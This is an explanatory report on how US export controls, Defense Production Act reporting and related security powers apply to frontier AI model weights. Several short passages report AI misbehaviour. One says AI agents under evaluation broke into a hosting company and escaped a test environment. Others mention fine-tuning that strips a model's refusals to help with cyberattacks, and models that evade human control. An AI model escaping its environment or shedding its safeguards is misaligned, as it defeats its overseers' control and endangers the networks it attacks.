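# Using export controls and national security law against the risks of frontier AI models

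## What use-based AI rules miss and which security powers already exist

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreigners. They are part of national security law, which also lets governments demand information from industry, keep inventions secret, screen foreign investors and refuse suppliers they distrust. Legislators wrote most of this law with weapons, nuclear material and machine tools in mind. Since 2023 the United States has directed parts of it at frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, without first passing a statute for the purpose.

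A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes them as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers or a partner's, and customers send in prompts and receive replies. A stolen or published copy works as well as the original, and the developer cannot recall it. Serious harm can therefore arise during training or storage, or through theft, publication or general access, before anyone puts the model to a particular use or independently of any such use. Many AI rules do not cover these upstream risks.

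### A rule that follows the use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves some of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, and its *Annex III* lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. Nearly every entry concerns systems "intended to be used" for a stated task.

A firm might build a tool on a general-purpose model to filter job applications and rank candidates. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists this use, so under the classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the tool is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. (A tool that profiles people never gets this exemption.) If the tool is high-risk, the firm must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and establish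 that it conforms to the Act before selling it. A second firm that builds an email assistant on the same model has none of these obligations, because its product has a different intended purpose. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions and sales materials.

This design is sensible for hiring, because the harm, an unfair rejection, occurs when the tool is used, and the firm that sells the tool is well placed to prevent it. The design has also been slow to put into practice. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its recitals, the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028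 for AI in already regulated products, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 6*.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the underlying model from the developer's servers. It would not declare an intended purpose to any regulator. The Act requires high-risk systems to have adequate cybersecurity, but that duty covers the hiring tool, whose seller may never have held the weights.

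Publishing the weights of a general-purpose model on the internet also falls outside the Annex III list, because the developer is not offering a system for hiring, credit scoring or border control. The model may give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, but attacking a network is not a listed use. A company that later builds a hiring tool on the model takes on the high-risk duties, but an attacker who uses it does not, and would be unlikely to comply even if he did.

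The EU AI Act is also hard to apply to harm during training or testing, because it mostly takes effect once a system or model reaches the market. Article 2(8), reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25 gives respect for scientific freedom and support for innovation as the reasons. Yet AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, can do damage at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The Act does cover testing "in real world conditions", but it defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an unplanned escape from a test environment fits that definition badly.

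One of the 2026 amendments is based partly on what a system can do. It bans systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. The ban covers systems whose makers never intended such images if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the makers have not taken reasonable precautions. But it applies to providers only once they place the system on the market or put it into service, and the recitals to the European Union regulation leave them free to develop the underlying capability.

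Some newer laws do apply to the model itself. The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These laws only partly close the gap. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house, and argues that it often should. The question matters in practice, since GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

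### The powers already on the books

To use security law, an official in Washington has to find a border crossing, a foreign person, a government contract or some other fact on which the relevant statute depends, but does not have to ask whether a model will screen job applicants, as a use-based rule might require. The table sets out the main American powers.

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | What triggers it |
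|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Defense Production Act, section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) | The president, with industrial surveys in the hands of the Commerce Department | A government demand for information that it needs for national defence |
| Export licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801–4852) | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS); other departments review applications | An item leaves the country, moves between foreign countries or reaches a foreign person |
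| Secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act (35 U.S.C. 181); Executive Order 13526 on classified information | The head of the patent office, at a defence agency's instance; officials with classification authority | A patent application; or information that the government owns, produces or controls |
| Contract and clearance | Procurement law; Executive Order 12829 and 32 CFR part 117 on facility clearances | The contracting agency; for most defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | A company accepts a government contract or needs access to classified information |
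| Investment review | Defense Production Act, section 721 (50 U.S.C. 4565) | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS); only the president can prohibit a deal | A foreign investor gains control of a US business, or certain rights in a sensitive one |
| Supplier exclusion | 10 U.S.C. 3252 for defence; 41 U.S.C. 4713 for federal agencies generally; emergency-powers law and Executive Order 13873 for foreign adversaries' technology | The defence secretary; agency heads; the Commerce Department | A government purchase; or a transaction in technology with ties to a foreign adversary |

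Some of these powers have a less durable legal basis than others. The classification and clearance systems depend largely on executive orders, which a president can rewrite. Section 705 is in a part of the Defense Production Act that lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. Most rows of the table have a foreign or governmental element in the last column. The exceptions are the reporting power, which needs only a defence purpose, and the secrecy order, which an American inventor can trigger by applying for a patent.

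### How an export control works

Of the six, the export licence has the most elaborate procedures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used it on AI models. *Part 732* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which explains the order in which an exporter should read the rules, bases an exporter's obligations on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Suppose an American developer wants to place a copy of a closed model's weights on a partner's server abroad.

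The developer first asks whether the weights are an item subject to the EAR. An item is a commodity, software or "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from American technology. This includes closed weights on an American server but generally not published weights, because the same Part excludes most software and technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.

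Export controls also fit services poorly because they were built around items. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not covered by the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a developer exports anything by answering a foreigner's prompt, and Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

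A developer whose weights are subject to the EAR checks the Commerce Control List to see whether it needs a licence. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models and removed it in November 2026. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Exporters classify their own items, though they may ask BIS for a ruling. An honest mistake in classification does not excuse a missing licence. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry goes into a basket category called EAR99, and with 4E091 gone, most model weights probably belong there.

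Whether an export needs a licence then depends on its destination and recipient. For a listed item, the entry states a reason for control, such as national security, and a table called the Country Chart shows whether that reason requires a licence for the destination country. EAR99 items are not subject to the chart, but they are subject to the checks on end users and end uses, which apply to everything under the EAR. So the developer could probably send unlisted weights to a commercial partner in France without a licence, but would need one to send the same file to a military-intelligence body in China.

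When the rules require a licence, a licence exception may remove the need to apply. But exceptions are generally unavailable when the licence is required because of who the recipient is or the end use, rather than because the item is on the control list.

The last step is the decision on the application, where the published review policy matters a great deal. For 4E091, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports a licence requirement for every destination and a presumption of denial for most of them. For the data-centre controls of November 2026, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports case-by-case review. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, while case-by-case review lets BIS negotiate conditions but makes the outcome hard for applicants to predict.

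The EAR define an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes an upload to a foreign server. An upload with strong end-to-end encryption is exempt if no third party gets the means of decryption and the sender does not deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. The definition also covers the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting a foreign colleague inspect the technology on a screen can be enough. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a closed model but would affect the developer's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including researchers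 who could fix the problem that worried the government.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without using the list, by sending a company an is-informed letter saying that a stated export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no published rule or comment period. The version of this power for foreign-made items, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Part 734, lets only two named officials give such notice or direct others to give it, and requires oral notice to be confirmed in writing within two working days. The public may learn little about these letters. According to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, when BIS stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the only public record was Nvidia's own securities filing, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The Commerce Department used the same kind of letter in June 2026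 to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The head of BIS later told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Four questions about any power

The letter is quick and narrow, while other powers in the table are slower or broader. An official choosing among them needs to know four things about each.

A security power may apply to an item, a piece of information, a company or a transaction. A power over transactions does not cover a model that nobody is selling.

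A developer with American staff, customers and investors, no government contract and no patent application triggers almost none of the powers in the table except the reporting power, however dangerous its model is.

BIS can act faster than CFIUS. It can send a letter in an afternoon, and according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule was expected to take effect three days after its release. A CFIUS review can take 45 days, and an investigation after it can take another 45.

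The powers also differ in what they let the government order. A demand for reports only produces information. Refusing an export licence stops a transfer, but the developer can keep training the model domestically. An exclusion order ends sales to the government, though the developer can still sell the same product to everyone else.

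## Making developers report: the Defense Production Act and what replaced it

Of the American security powers, the power to require reports is the easiest to trigger. It comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War, to prepare industry for military production. The Commerce Department used this power to question AI developers in January 2024 and then proposed making the reports an ongoing requirement. President Trump revoked the executive order behind these efforts in January 2025. His administration has since built a voluntary scheme that collects different information.

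### Two powers in one statute

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person", as long as the information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS carries out these studies through mandatory surveys, typically asking about employment, supply chains, finances and research. The government must keep the answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

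Title I of the DPA lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders, which officials call "rated". Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.

The government can use section 705 to demand documents and Title I to order goods or services. Neither provision expressly allows it to prohibit a company from training or releasing a model.

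### The reporting order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to collect information from two groups. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the details in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

One group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

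- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

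Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they did not train models themselves.

The order set interim technical thresholds for both groups, and BIS proposed to change some of them.

| Subject of the report | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
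| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | The same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | A theoretical 10²⁰ operations a second, with links above 100 gigabits a second, in one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links above 300 gigabits a second |

BIS released the proposal on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). It would have required companies to email BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to complete a deficient answer and seven to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm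 this for seven more quarters.

The proposal applied to American companies and their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. But BIS estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

Some companies reported in response to a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to the developers it had identified. The proposed rule confirms that BIS collected this information, but does not name the companies or describe their answers. The quarterly reports never began. The rule that would have required them was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked Executive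 Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

### How to count to 10²⁶

A developer can estimate the training compute of a standard language model before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. (BIS also counted a multiplication with an addition as two operations.) Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

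Take a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

A training run of about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations is just above the reporting threshold. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 12 days to complete it at its full theoretical rate. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the theoretical rate, the run would take about 30 days. A cluster of this size contains roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting their speed at the 16-bit precision common in training.

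The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. The same cluster would reach it in 17 minutes, so a university could reach it with a much smaller machine.

### What the threshold misses

Counting operations is attractive because a company knows the number in advance. A duty based on test results could not have given BIS six months' notice, because nobody can red-team a model before it exists. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

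As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. If better data and methods cut the requirement to a third, a model as capable as the one in the example would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and its developer would not have to report it. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds. BIS suggested that updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which implies raising the threshold as large training runs became common. But BIS would have had to lower the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains.

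Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, causes a different problem. BIS counted fine-tuning as training and proposed a reporting threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, but it did not say whether to add up successive runs on the same model. On a natural reading of the proposed rule, a company that downloaded an open-weight model and used 10²² operations to remove its refusals to help with cyberattacks would have had nothing to report.

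A model can also become more capable when its user runs it with more computation. The 500-billion-parameter model needs about 10¹² operations to produce a token. If it works through ten million tokens on one hard problem, perhaps as several agents in parallel, it uses about 10¹⁹ operations. That is a ten-millionth of the training threshold, and these operations would not count toward it anyway because they are not training. The cluster reports would have helped a little, since owners had to declare any large enough cluster, whatever it was running. But BIS could not have learned from a cluster's location and speed what its users' agents could do.

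### Whether the DPA allows standing safety reports

BIS was using a statute about industrial production to collect safety test results. Whether the law allowed this depends mainly on how broadly one reads section 705.

The case against starts with the requirement that the information help the government enforce or administer the DPA. The Act lets the government place priority orders, allocate supplies, finance production and study industry. It does not set up a system for judging whether a commercial model is safe enough for the public. On this reading, demanding red-team results serves a regulatory programme that Congress never enacted.

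Critics can also point to the definition of "national defense", which lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few other programmes, plus "any directly related activity". Most users of a general-purpose model are doing none of these things. BIS also wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company stayed above the thresholds, whereas a study normally ends.

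This objection fits a wider complaint that presidents have stretched the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, though his main concern is subsidies. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, traces the expansion of the Act's purposes to the end of the Cold War.

Defenders have good textual arguments too. Section 705 applies to "any person" and leaves the need for the information to the president's discretion. It "includes" industry studies, which suggests that the power covers more than studies. BIS also connected each kind of information to defence production. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models and whether defence suppliers would be able to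 get them. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on.

BIS's last argument was that adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and that the defence industry had to prepare for this. This argument has the weakest connection with production. BIS wanted the results of tests on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, and justified this partly by the need to decide whether to invest in the industrial base. Such results would more naturally be used to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. The mention of homeland security in the Act's definition helps BIS, but a court might still conclude that the requirement was really safety regulation.

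The one-off survey of January 2024 was probably lawful, since it resembled what BIS does in other industries. The standing duty to report was more open to legal challenge, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. President Trump revoked the order before any court decided whether the duty was lawful. A later president could issue a similar order without new legislation as long as section 705 remained in force, but it would face the same legal objections.

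### The threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA for a different purpose, to make Anthropic loosen its terms for military use of its Claude models. Those terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the department to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He gave the company until 27 February to agree and threatened to invoke the DPA if it refused. He also threatened to exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the DPA.

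Rozenshtein argued at the time that the legality of such an order would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. A demand for the existing model without the contractual limits is easier to defend. Anthropic already sold Claude to the government, and Title I lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a defence order to accept it. But the Commerce Department's rules on rated orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms. The Pentagon could have answered that a supplier cannot use its standard terms to defeat a power meant to override its commercial preferences.

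A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be harder to defend. The same rules allow a supplier to reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. The government would have to treat the retrained model as a minor variation on one Anthropic already supplies. Since the Pentagon never issued an order, no court has ruled on either kind of demand.

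The episode also matters for anyone who wants to use the DPA to make AI safer, because the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to remove some of the safeguards that developers had to report under the 2023 order.

### Whether these powers are in force

Like section 705, the Title I powers over contracts expire unless Congress renews them. Both lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the lapse, but companies still had to carry out existing ones.

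Congress has since renewed the powers for a few months at a time. It first extended them to 30 January 2026 and then, in the annual defence act, to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Most recently, section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a temporary spending bill, extended them to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

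Both powers therefore remained in force through the autumn of 2026 and were due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acted again. The administration was still using the Act, and on 22 October the president invoked its financing powers for oil production, as reported in Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A few of the Act's provisions are permanent, including the one that authorizes CFIUS's investment reviews.

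H.R. 7688, now before Congress, would renew the Act for five years and change its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The short extensions are a problem for a reporting duty because BIS's proposed rule would have asked companies about their plans for the next six months, while H.R. 6500 extended the power behind the rule by only ten weeks.

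### The voluntary substitute

The second Trump administration returned to the subject through testing agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, and it continued its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

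On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that officials worried models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help attackers break into critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have required companies to give the government access 90 days before release, but the signed order shortened this to 30 days.

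The order told officials to develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. WIRED instead counts the 30 days back from the public release.

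The order also states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as an "early look" at powerful models. Ropes & Gray accept that the scheme is voluntary in form but emphasise how much institutional machinery it creates. A developer that wants federal customers may not feel entirely free to decline.

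The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It presented a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A developer outside the briefing might therefore have to decide whether to join a scheme without seeing its terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller developers.

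On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a further voluntary agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, though bills in Congress would make audits mandatory. On 4 October the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

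### What each approach obtains

The most valuable part of the voluntary scheme is that it gives the government access to the model itself. Under the 2023 order, a developer ran its own red-team tests and reported the results, and BIS could ask follow-up questions but had no copy to test. Under the 2026 order, the government can run its own tests, including classified ones that a company could not. The 2026 order also sets its threshold by capability, so it could cover a model that is good at breaking into networks even if its training used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that the 2023 order set as its threshold. The government can also help decide who gets the model first, which gives the people who defend important networks time to fix weaknesses.

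The reporting duty covered earlier stages of a model's development. BIS would have learned about a large training run up to six months before it began, and would have known who held the weights and how well they were protected. The published descriptions of the 2026 order concern access to a model shortly before release, which may be too late if a spy has already copied the weights or the model has already caused damage inside the company. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, while the 2023 order covered biological weapons and models that evade human control.

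The reporting duty also applied to companies that did not want to cooperate, whereas a developer can leave the 2026 scheme, or never join, without breaking any law. This difference matters less while the largest American developers have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and more if a new company reaches the frontier or an existing one has something to hide. However, companies wrote their own answers under the reporting duty, and BIS had few ways to check them. With both schemes, officials could compare a company's reports with the government's tests of its model.

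## Licensing the export of model weights: the 2025 AI diffusion rule

Neither the reporting duty nor the voluntary scheme could stop a developer from sending a copy of its model abroad. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control such exports with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of this rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for the weights of advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text of 4E091 stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026.

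### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and defined a parameter as any value learned during training. The count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning, a point the 2024 reporting proposal had left unclear. The count excluded the collection and curation of training data. A developer that used another large model to generate its training data might have argued that this computation was excluded too.

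BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because controls on smaller models would have been ineffective, since their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Officials also expected models above the threshold to make activities such as building weapons or attacking networks significantly easier.

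Two notes to the entry excluded some models. Note 1 excluded published weights, consistent with how the EAR generally treats published information. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Note 2 was meant to exclude closed models weaker than the best published one. Officials at the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to work out how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations would need no export licence under this entry. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. But because the test compared operations, it could have exempted a closed model that was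 better than every published one, if its developer had trained it unusually efficiently.

Note 1 also allowed some private fine-tuning of published models. The preamble to the rule puts the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25 per cent of the Note 2 figure, whichever is higher. Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that this is also the Note 2 figure. A company downloads the model, trains it further and keeps the result to itself:

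- With 1.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶. This is above the threshold, but the extra training is within the allowance, so the new weights are not controlled.
- With 3 × 10²⁵ extra operations, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. The allowance is 25 per cent of 9 × 10²⁵, or 2.25 × 10²⁵, and the company has exceeded it. The new weights are controlled unless it publishes them.

Exporters classifying their own models could rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the two agencies.

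### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS argued that even one leak, for instance to a terrorist group, could be permanent. A worldwide requirement would also let BIS attach conditions to exports it was willing to allow.

In the same rule, BIS created the only licence exception that applied to weights, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It depended on a list of 19 places: the United States, 12 European countries including Britain, France and Germany, and Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in a listed place could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China and Russia.

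The company also had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres (paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748). This condition appears to have applied in allied countries too. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with these paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule, including the licence requirement that the security conditions were supposed to support.

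Anyone who could not use the exception had to apply for a licence, and the rule was badly drafted on how those applications would be reviewed. One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to every application involving weights. Another limits that presumption to destinations outside the list and applies a presumption of approval to listed ones. The regulation, section 742.6(b)(14), presumes denial when the end user's headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the list, wherever the weights are going. A court would probably have followed the regulation over the preamble, but an exporter would have had to take both into account.

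The rule was more lenient toward foreign employees. Section 742.6(a)(13) waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in listed places, whatever the employees' nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without an export licence under 4E091, though a visiting Chinese researcher might have needed one.

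### Weights trained abroad

A model that a French company trains in France is not an American item. BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l), to reach such models. Foreign direct product rules extend US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

BIS applied the idea by treating a data centre as a factory. Weights above the 4E091 threshold became subject to the EAR if the "complete plant" or "major component" of a plant that produced them was outside the United States and was itself an advanced chip, server or similar item under US export control. The rule applied wherever the weights were going, and they remained subject to it after further training, even on uncontrolled equipment.

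Suppose the French company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia servers near Paris, and an Indian bank wants a copy for its own computers in Mumbai. The French company would need a licence from BIS, even though neither company is American and the file never passes through the United States. Since India is not on the list, BIS would presumptively refuse. The French company could send a copy to a German customer under the AIA exception if the customer's facility met the requirements in the security paragraphs.

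This provision's reach depended on the dominance of American chip technology. It would not have covered a developer that trained entirely on chips outside US control, or one that published its weights. BIS would also have struggled to enforce the provision against a company with no American business to lose, although it could have threatened the company's future supply of chips.

BIS also addressed the reverse case, in which a foreign-owned company trains a model inside the United States on rented computers. Once the cloud provider hands over the finished weights, the customer can quickly send them to its parent abroad. The rule therefore added a warning, "red flag 28", to BIS's compliance guidance for customers with headquarters or parents outside the list. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer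 to do so. Otherwise, the provider risked liability for aiding a violation.

### One developer, two data centres

An American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that is stronger than any published model. The developer wants to put copies in Germany, which is on the list, and in Poland, which is not, to serve nearby customers faster.

The developer has found a local hosting company in Germany. Uploading the weights is an export, and 4E091 requires a licence for every destination, so the developer tries to use the AIA exception. The host is headquartered in a listed country and has no foreign parent, so if its facility meets the requirements in the three security paragraphs, the developer can upload the weights without applying to BIS. The developer also does not have to file a report, because the exception's reporting duty covers only large chip orders. If the facility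 falls short, the developer can improve it or apply for a licence, which BIS will presumptively grant, according to the preamble.

In Poland, whether the exception applies depends on who receives the weights. If the developer's subsidiary runs the data centre, the exception still applies because the ultimate parent is in the United States, but the facility must meet the same security requirements. If a Polish company receives the weights, the exception does not apply because the company is headquartered in Poland. The developer can apply for a licence, but BIS will presume that it should refuse, even if the Polish company's security is excellent.

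| Who receives the weights | Data centre in Germany | Data centre in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in a listed country, with adequate security | No application needed | No application needed |
| Company based in a listed country, without adequate security | Licence needed; the preamble presumes approval | Licence needed; the preamble presumes denial, but the regulation contains no presumption |
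| Polish company | Licence needed; the regulation presumes denial, but the preamble presumes approval | Licence needed; both presume denial |

If BIS refused the license, the developer could still serve its Polish customers from Germany, because the rule imposed no new restriction on access through applications or programming interfaces. BIS wanted to control where copies of the weights were stored while leaving foreigners free to use the models.

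### Reasons and objections

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI out of adversaries' hands while sharing its benefits with partner countries, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave a more direct safety reason. It said that if the strongest models spread in stages, officials and developers would have time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before its weights were stored worldwide.

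Industry criticised the rule. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, told the press that it would do nothing for American security and would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Jason Oxman, head of the trade group the Information Technology Industry Council, warned that it could fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. He also accused the government of rushing a complex rule without properly consulting industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

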